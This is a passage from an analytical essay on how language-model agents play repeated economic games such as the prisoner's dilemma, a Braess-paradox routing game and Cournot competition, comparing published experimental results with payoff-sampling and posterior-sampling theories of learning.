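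Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Part of the spread may come from differences in opponents, because 16 mostly cheaper models played each other as well as scripted strategies, while nine larger models played only the scripted strategies. Even among those nine, cooperation ranged from 23% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% for the most cooperative model.

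Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's previous move and how it behaved as the game approached its known end. The table shows results for four of the models.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
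| **GPT-4.1** | 90% | 47% | 1.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |

Three of these models clearly base their choices on their partner's last move. A player who sampled single actions would stop responding to her partner's moves once her trials were over, because she would keep playing the action that won. A player who sampled whole strategies could adopt a conditional one such as tit-for-tat. But these agents started every match with no record of earlier matches, so they had no real trials of strategies to compare.

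Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through the ninth round and defected in the tenth, as a player using a threshold strategy does. This fits the calculation for two-round games, in which sampling supports substantial cooperation in the first round and very little in the second. It also fits the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, which Affonso prefers, in which players cooperate early to keep their partners cooperating. People who have played many such games come to play in much the same way.

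Affonso explains Claude's cooperation in the last round differently, as a value that the model holds whether or not cooperating benefits it. The evidence is that Claude mentions fairness more often in its written reasoning, 4.7 times per 1,000 words against 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. A simpler explanation is that Claude kept copying its partner and ignored the end of the game. Overall, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5% of the time after its partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. That share is plausible because its partners cooperated in 72% of earlier rounds. (This calculation is new.) Affonso concedes that the models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

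### A new partner every round

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared matches against one partner with games in which partners changed every round. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. They prompted each agent to earn as many points as it could. The agents stated a probability for each action and software sampled from those probabilities, which avoids the models' trouble with randomising.

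Their prisoner's dilemma uses Osborne's payoffs. If both players defect, they earn a total of 2, and each player who cooperates instead raises that total by 1, so the average payoff per player minus 1 equals the rate of cooperation.

| | Average payoff | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Single play** | 1.10 | 10% |
| **Same partner throughout** | 1.77 | 77% |
| **New partner each round, with that partner's history** | 1.41 | 41% |
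| **The same, with earlier partners' histories too** | 1.36 | 36% |
| **A mediator can choose for the players** | 1.83 | 83% |
| **Players can agree on payments to each other** | 1.84 | 84% |

In the three repeated versions, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the last two rows, the agents proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them. Cooperation can be part of an equilibrium in every row except the first.

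With these payoffs l is 1, so S(k) predicts that everyone defects, whatever k is. The 36% to 41% cooperation among changing partners therefore resembles the intermediate cooperation that S(k) can predict with other payoffs only by coincidence. These partners also aren't really strangers, because each can see what the other has done, so an agent that cooperates now may be treated better by someone else later.

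The single play is the fairer comparison, and the newer models nearly always defected in it. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time and accounts for most of the 10% cooperation rate. S(k) predicts defection here, but so does any theory in which players avoid dominated actions, so this agreement is only weak evidence of sampling.

One of the other games would make a better test with a small change. In Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. S(1) predicts that nobody contributes, and in single plays hardly any model except GPT-4o did. If the multiplier were 1.8, keeping the unit would still be the dominant action, but the S(1) prediction would jump to 28%, as in Sethi's example. Nash equilibrium predicts no contributions in either case. (The prediction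 for 1.5 is a new calculation.)

Cooperation among changing partners also varied with the length of the game, in a way that neither theory predicts. When agents saw only their current partner's history, they cooperated in 54% of rounds if the game continued with probability 0.7, but in only 32% if it continued with probability 0.9. A longer future should make a good reputation more worth keeping, and S(k) does not depend on the length of the game. When agents kept the same partner throughout, cooperation stayed between 77% and 86% in every setting.

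Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of users who gradually move to whichever model earns the most. With a fixed partner, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 77% to 98%, because the models that cooperated with each other did best. In a payoff-sampling version, the models would be the strategies, and each user would try every model in a few matches and keep the one with the highest total payoff. Nobody seems to have run this version, but the published payoffs for each pair of models would be a good starting point.

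### Changing the payoffs

Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma happen to vary g and l separately. In all of them, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The S(2) shares below are newly calculated for players who meet a new partner every time.

| Version | Both defect | Lone defector | g | l | S(2) cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canonical** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 26% |
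| **Medium** | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 24.5% |
| **Harsh** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 24.5% |
| **Mild** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

Affonso calls the last version mild because a lone defector gains less in it. Under payoff sampling, it is the harshest of the four, because a cooperator who meets a defector gives up 2 points, while mutual cooperation is worth only 1 point more than mutual defection. The other three should produce nearly equal levels of cooperation, regardless of how tempting it is to defect.

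The published cooperation rates combine these four games with six others, so they don't show whether the models follow this pattern. Anyone could separate the games using the public raw data. But the players kept the same partner for ten rounds, so a low rate in the mild version might also reflect how they reacted to each other. A cleaner experiment would keep the same payoffs but have the models play only once, or play with changing partners whose history they can't see.

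There is less evidence on the third prediction, that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has no effect. Foster found that prizes ten times as large barely changed the models' choices in matching pennies. But Affonso cites a 2026 study of high-stakes games as evidence that models cooperate differently when more is at stake. If a change in scale alone caused that difference, it would count against S(k) for every k. QRE with a fixed λ predicts that players defect more as the payoffs grow, so the direction of the change would matter too.

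### Eighteen drivers

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) gave language models almost the same problem that Osborne and Rubinstein's newcomer faces in choosing a road to work. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o each chose a road in each of 40 rounds. Each round, an agent received 400 points minus the cost of its journey. The researchers adapted the instructions from a 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, in which groups of 18 people played the same two games.

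The first game has two roads. Each has a wide stretch, where a driver loses 210 points, and a narrow stretch, where a driver loses 10 points for every driver on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each road and everyone loses 300 points.

The second game adds a bridge that joins the two narrow stretches into a third route, which avoids the wide stretches. A driver loses at most 180 points on a narrow stretch, even with everyone on it, so crossing the bridge saves a driver at least 30 points whatever the others do. The new route therefore strictly dominates the original ones. But when all 18 drivers take it, each loses 360 points, more than they lost before the bridge existed. This is Braess's paradox, and it makes the second game a prisoner's dilemma with 18 players.

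The experiment suits sampling theory better than a two-player match does. One driver among 18 has little influence on the rest, so trying a road doesn't provoke the others the way defecting against a tit-for-tat player does.

The researchers changed only how the prompt described past rounds, in three ways:

- Agents saw either the full transcript, including their own earlier reasoning, or a short summary of each round.
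- They learned either their payoff or their regret, which is how much more the best route would have earned them in that round.
- They saw either only their own choices or the number of drivers on each route as well.

The agents therefore played under eight different formats. Own choices with payoffs are enough for payoff sampling but not for action sampling. Regret is different from both. It compares the routes against the same drivers in the same round, so it leaves out the luck on which payoff sampling depends. (One of the paper's diagrams swaps the labels for own and everyone's choices, but the example prompts make clear which is which.)

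### How payoff samplers would drive

To see what the theory predicts here, suppose all 18 drivers are payoff samplers. The calculations in this part are new.

With two roads, each driver spends one round on each, in random order. If 11 drivers start on the upper road and 7 on the lower one, they swap in the second round, and the same 11 are together again on the lower road. Every driver meets the same traffic in both rounds, so both roads look equally good and everyone chooses at random. The quieter road then gets 7.3 of the 18 drivers on average, or 41%.

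This odd result arises because, in a closed group, everyone's trials depend on everyone else's. The prediction still matches S(1)'s prediction for a large population, in which players choose each road half the time.

With the bridge, trying each route once takes three rounds. While drivers are trying all the routes equally, they get about 160 points on the bridge and about 70 on the original roads. Each payoff depends on 17 other people, which averages out most of the luck, so about 99% of drivers would adopt the bridge after these trials. In a large population, too, everyone taking the bridge is the only S(1) equilibrium. If 20% of drivers were using the original roads, only about 2% of newcomers would adopt one of them.

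Sampling equilibrium and Nash equilibrium therefore predict the same outcome in both games, but players reach it differently. Someone who understood the costs would take the bridge from the start. Payoff samplers would average 17.0 drivers on the bridge over 40 rounds if they tried each route once, 16.2 if they tried each twice, and 15.3 if three times. Rapoport's human drivers averaged 14.8.

### What the drivers saw

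The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge, averaged over all 40 rounds. If they all chose at random, six would take it on average.

| | Own choices, payoffs | Everyone's choices, payoffs | Own choices, regrets | Everyone's choices, regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | 15.9 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| **Full transcript** | 8.3 | 4.7 | 17.5 | 9.9 |

When agents saw a summary of their own choices and payoffs, which is the information payoff sampling needs, the result was close to what payoff samplers would produce. The result, 15.9, falls between the figures for two and three trials of each route. This is the best numerical match with payoff sampling in the studies of repeated play covered here, but it isn't a strong one. An agent that drifted towards the bridge over 15 rounds could have the same average as one that tried every route twice and then settled. To tell them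 apart, a researcher would have to check each agent's sequence of choices to see whether it tried the routes equally often.

One agent's reasoning under this format resembles that of a payoff sampler. Goodyear and colleagues summarise what an agent wrote in the last round of one run for each format. The agent under this format compared the payoffs it had received on each route and did not consider what other drivers might do. With two roads, an agent under the same format also looked at past payoffs, but it preferred its road partly because the payoffs there had been more consistent. A payoff sampler considers only the average payoff and ignores variation.

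Other results don't fit payoff sampling. A payoff sampler would ignore the other drivers' choices, so showing them should make no difference, but it reduced the number of drivers on the bridge from 15.9 to 10.9 with a summary and from 8.3 to 4.7 with a full transcript. Action sampling explains the results even less well. The bridge is the best reply to any traffic, so an action sampler would take it in every round, and information about the others could only help her. Yet the agents with this information avoided the bridge most.

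The agents that avoided the bridge seem to have done so because they expected others to crowd it. One agent with a summary of everyone's choices reasoned that the bridge would be congested if everyone else thought the same way, and looked for a route that balanced its payoff against that risk. Congestion was a real risk, but avoiding the bridge was still a mistake, because the original routes use the same narrow stretches of road. This mistake sometimes left the agents better off as a group. Payoffs in the second game were generally higher when agents had full transcripts, because fewer of them took the bridge.

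Regret helped a great deal in the second game. A driver on the bridge always has a regret of zero, while a driver on either of the other roads always has at least 30, so the best route is easy to see from the record.

Payoffs are less clear because they change with the traffic. The bridge pays 160 when six drivers use it but only 40 when all of them do. Suppose an agent got 160 on its first trip across the bridge, 70 on each of the other roads and then 40 on every later crossing. After five crossings, its average from the bridge would be 64, so the old roads would look better again, but it would get only about 10 if it went back to one of them. (These are also new calculations.) S(k) avoids this problem by assuming that the population doesn't change while a newcomer runs her trials. In a group that is learning together, early trials go out of date and can mislead an agent that keeps updating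 its averages.

### Crowding onto one road

In the game with two roads, the agents used each road equally often on average under nearly every format, but the split within individual rounds differed greatly between formats. With a summary, about 40% of drivers were on the quieter road, close to the 41% that random choice produces. With a full transcript, the share was closer to 15%, or fewer than three of the 18 drivers.

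Agents with a transcript tended to react only to the last round. If one road had been crowded, most of them switched to the other, which then became crowded. The same thing would happen if every driver used action sampling with the same sample, because they would all make the same mistake. In the theory, each player draws her own sample, so some see more traffic on one road and some on the other, and their choices balance out.

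The agents played differently because of how the prompt presented the past, not because of the information it contained. Even an agent that sees only its own payoff can work out the traffic in this game. Each road gives 190 points minus 10 for every driver on it, so a payoff of 60 means that 13 drivers were on the agent's road and 5 on the other. The transcript contained everything in the summary, plus the agent's earlier replies. No theory based only on payoffs and information would predict the difference in play.

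Goodyear and colleagues also simulated two standard learning algorithms. One uses only the payoff of the route it took, and the other uses the payoff every route would have given. They averaged 13.8 and 13.9 drivers on the bridge, respectively, so the extra information made almost no difference, whereas the language models' results depended heavily on the information they were given.

These results all come from a single model that is now old. The readings of its reasoning cover one agent per game and format, and Goodyear and colleagues call them anecdotal. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a current model and a program that makes each agent try every route equally often.

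### Fairness and reciprocity

Several researchers explain cooperation by the models' preferences rather than by how they learn. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) argue in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that fairness is central. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games. In one, agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers everyone's profit per unit.

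With two identical firms, the Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 5 units, for a profit of 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its partner had cut back. The agents cooperated less near the end of the match, and an agent played its best response in the last round.

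An output of 3.75 each could not be a sampling equilibrium among strangers. If everyone produced 3.75, a newcomer who tried 5.625 would earn 31.6 and adopt the higher output. The agents stay at 3.75 because each responds to the other.

Yao and colleagues describe the behaviour with a formula that adds a fraction of the partner's profit to the agent's own and subtracts a penalty for unequal output. They estimate the weights on these two terms from the agent's choice in each round. But each choice gives only one equation for two unknowns, so they can fit almost any choice by adjusting one weight or the other. Play in the last round is also hard to explain this way, because an agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have no reason to drop it when the game was about to end, unlike one that cooperated in order to be treated well.

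The prompts weaken the evidence further. When agents were told to consider only the current round, they converged on the Nash equilibrium. The agents that cooperated in the bidding game had been told that everyone would profit from lower bids. They had also been advised to signal by bidding low, to match a partner who did the same and to punish one who didn't, and they followed this advice. When agents were simply told to maximise total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions only slowly, and the result depended on where they had started.

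Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each of their agents' written explanations for 15 kinds of justification. Concern about unequal payoffs almost never appeared, while maximising one's own payoff was among the most common, possibly because the prompt had told the agents to do that. The reasons an agent states may not be the ones behind its choices, and this applies to Claude's mentions of fairness as much as to these agents' talk of self-interest.

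The evidence for reciprocity is better, because it comes from what the models did. Most of Affonso's models cooperated far more often after cooperation than after defection, and Yao and colleagues' agents punished and forgave. But Tewolde and colleagues found that when partners changed, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no history, which reciprocity doesn't explain.

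### Familiar games and prompt wording

Models may also be repeating what their training text says about the prisoner's dilemma. Neutral labels may not prevent this, because the payoffs alone may be enough to identify the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma was the easiest of their games for the models partly because it is so common in training text.

The researchers' own results give some reason for doubt, because a game's fame alone would not produce the differences they found between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a fixed partner got 77% of the way from the payoff of universal defection to that of universal cooperation. They got only 33% of the way in the public goods game, which is also very well known, and 89% in a version of the trust game that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tried on AI agents before.

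The road experiment supports the same conclusion. Its instructions and travel costs come from a published study of Braess's paradox, so a model that recognised the paradox would be expected to take the bridge. When given a full transcript of everyone's choices and payoffs, GPT-4o took the bridge less often than it would have by choosing at random.

The effect of the prompt is the best supported of these explanations, because researchers changed the prompt while keeping the game the same. GPT-4 became forgiving when the prompt mentioned mistakes, and the average number of drivers on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7 depending only on how the prompt reported earlier rounds. Payoff sampling can't account for that whole range, even with a different number of trials for each format, because over 40 rounds, trying each of the three routes equally often never brings the average below six, however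 many trials there are.

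## Agents that sample a guess about the opponent and respond to it

An agent can sample a guess about its opponent's strategy and play the best response to that guess. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, agents that do this eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If language-model agents work this way, the departures from Nash equilibrium that payoff sampling predicts should fade as the agents gain experience.

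The idea builds on posterior sampling. A posterior is an agent's beliefs given the evidence so far. A posterior sampler draws one hypothesis from these beliefs, drawing likelier ones more often, and acts as if it were true. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation of expected payoff does, because the models produce their answers partly at random.

### Drawing a strategy and planning against it

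Kang calls the procedure posterior-sampling best response. In each round, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It uses the history to update its beliefs about which strategy the opponent is following.
2. It draws one strategy from those beliefs.
3. It works out what each of its own plans for the rest of the game would earn against that strategy.
4. It plays the next move of the best plan.

In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −5. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.75, and the agent thinks its opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects. If it draws grim trigger, it expects a total of 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 from cooperating throughout and only 5 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it draws "always defects", it expects −5 from each round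 in which it cooperates and 0 from each round in which it defects, so it defects.

The agent therefore cooperates in the first round with the probability it assigns to grim trigger. A player who maximised her expected payoff would instead cooperate for certain if that probability were above 5/12, or about 42%.

Acting on a single draw can lower an agent's payoff when the agent is unsure of the opponent's strategy. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This limit is 0.18 when beliefs are split 90–10 between two strategies, and about 0.02 when they are split 99–1. The loss therefore approaches zero as the evidence concentrates the agent's beliefs on one strategy, or on a group of strategies that the agent would answer with the same plan.

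### What the theorem assumes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the classic result in this area, which Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always best-respond to them, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that those beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen.

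Kang extends the result to players who respond to a single draw. With probability one, the players reach a round after which their play is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The approximation can be as close as one likes, but the theorem doesn't establish how many rounds it takes to reach that round.

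For posterior sampling, Kang assumes that each agent chooses from a finite list of possible opponent strategies and that the true one is on the list. The history must also gradually rule out the wrong strategies, except those that would make no difference to the agent's plans. The agent only has to learn about the path the players actually follow, so it can remain wrong about how the opponent would have reacted to moves nobody made. This restriction matters because Nachbar showed in 1997 that learning every possible reaction can be incompatible with always playing a best response.

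The theorem also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. Kang compares two payoffs for each player. The first is the most she can get by committing to one action when her opponent best-responds to it. The second is the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to when she best-responds to him. If the first is lower than the second for every player, Kang excludes the game. In matching pennies, a player who commits to Head or Tail loses 1, but her opponent can't hold her below an average of 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. In Osborne's prisoner's dilemma, both payoffs are 1, so it does.

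A new calculation using the same test shows that the theorem also does not cover Foster's version of matching pennies or the six constant-sum games from Bonn. These are among the games where other theories most clearly fit people's choices better than Nash equilibrium does.

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes another form of posterior sampling, for players who don't know exactly how their game works. Each player draws one hypothesis about the game, computes an equilibrium for it and plays her part in that equilibrium. In matching pennies, such a player would randomize because the equilibrium is mixed.

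Even where Kang's theorem applies, it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose two posterior samplers play the prisoner's dilemma above, and each initially assigns probability p to the other playing grim trigger and 1 − p to it always defecting. If both draw grim trigger, both cooperate, rule out "always defects" and go on cooperating. In every other case, at least one of them defects in the first round, and both defect from then on. They end up cooperating with probability p², which is 25% if p is 50% and 81% if p is 90%. (These are also new calculations.) Both outcomes are consistent with Nash equilibrium, but the agents' initial beliefs largely determine which one they reach.

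This example also shows a problem with the assumption that the true strategy is on the list. Before the first round, each agent is a posterior sampler whose move is random, which neither grim trigger nor "always defects" describes. Play still settles down because, after one round, each agent behaves exactly as one of the two strategies would. Kang points out that even a learning opponent follows a fixed rule that turns histories into moves, but a short list of simple strategies may not contain that rule.

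### Five games, three decision rules

Kang tested the procedure with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, playing against a copy of itself. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, the games were:

- **Promotions:** two brands each choose a regular price, a promotion or a price war, and do best by taking turns to run promotions.
- **Samaritan:** one player decides whether to help the other, who decides whether to work.
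- **Lemons:** a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

The model used three decision rules: unaided play, predict-then-act and posterior sampling. In unaided play, it chose a move directly with its reasoning mode off. In predict-then-act, it used the predict-first prompt of Akata and colleagues. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 in 20 matches for each game and rule.

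One experiment counted a round as equilibrium play if the moves matched either an equilibrium of the stage game or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Another counted only the cooperative equilibrium. Its prompt described that equilibrium and instructed the agent to "strongly expect" its opponent to follow it.

| | Any equilibrium: unaided | Predict-then-act | Posterior sampling | Cooperative target: unaided | Predict-then-act | Posterior sampling |
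|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the sexes** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| **Promotions** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Samaritan** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| **Lemons** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The "any equilibrium" score is lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as correct, so two agents that always defected would score 100%. Their play would also match the payoff-sampling prediction. In this game, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 5, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3 more than mutual defection, so l is 5/3. At that value, S(k) predicts that strangers all defect with one, two or three trials.

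The cooperative target is a harder test, and only posterior sampling passed it. This agrees with another of Kang's theorems, by which predict-then-act agents reach an equilibrium of the stage game if their predictions become accurate. These agents look only one round ahead, so they have no reason to keep up cooperation that depends on later rewards and punishments.

In another version, the agents didn't know the payoffs. After each round, they saw both players' moves and their own payoff with random noise added. The posterior sampler drew a possible payoff table as well as a possible opponent strategy, then planned as before.

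| Unknown payoffs | Any equilibrium: unaided | Predict-then-act | Posterior sampling | Cooperative target: unaided | Predict-then-act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the sexes** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| **Promotions** | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| **Samaritan** | 69.1% | 60.0% | 90.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
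| **Lemons** | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Posterior sampling still did best on the cooperative target, though less reliably. In lemons, hiding the payoffs raised the unaided model's equilibrium play from 0% to 94.5%. This is hard to explain if the model was working out an equilibrium from the payoffs, and it suggests that the wording of the prompt had a large effect.

### Why payoff sampling leads elsewhere

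A posterior sampler's evidence grows with every round, whereas a payoff sampler tries each action only k times. Osborne and Rubinstein's first example shows how much this matters. There, *a* is the better action unless more than three quarters of opponents choose it. Suppose that half of them do, and that a posterior sampler initially considers 50% and 90% equally likely. The table shows how often it chooses *b* by mistake if it has seen equal numbers of *a* and *b*. (The figures are new calculations.)

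| Opponents' moves seen | Posterior sampler chooses *b* | Payoff sampler with k = 1 chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 25% |

The two players start out equally unreliable, but only the posterior sampler improves. If k grew with experience, payoff sampling would also approach Nash equilibrium in this game.

A posterior sampler evaluates all its plans against the same hypothesis, while a payoff sampler tests each action against a separate draw of the opponent's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that looks only one round ahead and responds to a single guess always defects, whatever the guess, because defecting is the better reply to either move.

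With Osborne's payoffs, a payoff sampler who tries each action once still prefers cooperating 25% of the time if half the population cooperates. Even a perfectly accurate belief about the population wouldn't prevent this if she imagined her trials, because she could imagine meeting a cooperator when she cooperates and a defector when she defects. A language model with a long history in its prompt could therefore make the same mistakes if it imagined only one trial of each action.

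Liu and colleagues describe an older agent, Hypothetical Mind, that looks only at the next move. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 10. Hypothetical Mind kept defecting against a tit-for-tat opponent, so it got 10 once and then 2 per round, while steady cooperation would have given it 6 per round.

Kang's agent can avoid this trap because each of its hypotheses is a whole strategy, including how the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. It cooperates when it expects that cooperating now will earn it more later. A payoff sampler cooperates because of lucky trials, whether or not it will meet the same partner again. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving agents a new, anonymous partner in every round, in the game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by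 3. Posterior samplers would never cooperate, whereas 28% of payoff samplers with k = 2 would.

It also matters whether the agent draws a strategy or a single move. Kang treats a predict-then-act agent whose prediction is random as a one-round version of posterior sampling. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, however, such an agent would behave like an action sampler with one observation. Even with accurate forecasts, a population of these agents would settle at 50% *a* instead of the Nash share of 75%. More evidence would improve their forecasts but not change this result.

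### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Kang's theorem assumes that agents' beliefs sharpen as Bayes' rule requires. Kang cites several papers for the view that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, but one of them gives evidence against it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derived tests that a Bayesian learner should pass, and the language models they examined failed them. For example, the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should have. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

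An agent's design can also keep evidence from accumulating. Kang's prompt tells the model that the opponent may have changed strategy and that recent rounds should count for more. This makes sense if the opponent does change, but a Bayesian who believed the opponent's strategy was fixed would give old rounds full weight.

Hypothetical Mind scores each hypothesis about the opponent. After every prediction, it adds 0.3 × (r − V) to the current score V, where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis only while its score is at least 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to reach this level, but a single mistake lowers the score to 0.4 or less, even after hundreds of correct predictions. The agent's memory is therefore closer to a small, fixed sample than to the growing evidence in Kang's theorem.

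It is also doubtful that the agent really samples. Kang's prompt asks the model to weigh the possible strategies internally and draw one at random, but even models given explicit probabilities tend to choose the most likely answer every time. The agent may therefore be responding to its best guess rather than a random draw. This matters little if the evidence eventually identifies the opponent's strategy, because a random draw would then nearly always match the best guess.

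### Do they act on the beliefs they state?

An agent could form good beliefs and then ignore them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical cases. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability included all of a model's information, then among patients given the same probability, the model's decisions shouldn't help predict who is ill. They did help, so the decisions reflected some information that the stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

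Kang cites an earlier version of this study as evidence that models' beliefs and decisions are systematically inconsistent, and uses it to argue that models don't maximise expected payoff. The current version gives that argument less support. Its tests also allow for noisy choices like those in logit QRE, so a model that doesn't always choose the best action isn't necessarily a posterior sampler.

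Smolin and Wilder provide broader evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments and finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, these predictions explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less consistent.

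Stronger models came closer to a threshold rule, choosing one action when their belief was above a certain level and the other when it was below. An agent that drew "ill" or "healthy" at random from its belief would order a test for 40% of patients when it thought the risk was 40%, and for 60% when it thought the risk was 60%. An agent with a threshold of 50% would test nobody in the first group and everybody in the second.

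A payoff sampler with few trials would usually change its choices gradually too, so the threshold pattern counts against both kinds of sampling. It suggests that strong models respond to their belief as a whole. Payoff sampling isn't needed to explain play that approaches Nash equilibrium, because players who best-respond to well-founded beliefs also approach it under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. But most of the beliefs in the threshold evidence concern fixed facts, such as whether a patient is ill. Even in Werewolf, the belief is about which role a player has, and predicting how an opponent will react over many rounds may be harder.

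To act on a belief, a model also needs a goal, and it may not adopt the one in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of following the ones the user specifies. An unaided model could therefore predict its opponent perfectly and still not play a Nash equilibrium of the game described in the prompt.

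### How much of the result comes from the added software?

In Kang's experiments, the language model's only part in the posterior-sampling procedure is to read the history and name one opponent strategy from a list. A program then simulates the agent's possible plans against that strategy and chooses the move. When payoffs are unknown, the program also does all the learning about them. The system's success shows that a small model can take part in equilibrium play with the right software, but not that the model would follow the same steps by itself.

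In the cooperative-target experiment, the model may not have had to infer anything, because the prompt named the strategy to expect and the model could repeat it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program would then find that cooperating was the best plan, and two such agents would cooperate from the first round. Kang accepts that the experiment tests whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan when they start with favourable beliefs. A useful control would run the same program without a language model, filling in the expected strategy automatically. If the control also scored close to 100%, the model's contribution would be small.

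The comparison with the unaided model is also weaker than it looks, because Kang switched off that model's reasoning. A fairer test would let it reason without a length limit or a prescribed procedure. Other models have cooperated without a planning program, as Tewolde and colleagues' agents usually did with a fixed partner.

The same caution would apply to an experiment that supported payoff sampling. A population of agents programmed to sample payoffs could reproduce an S(k) equilibrium almost exactly, even if no language model would choose that way unprompted.
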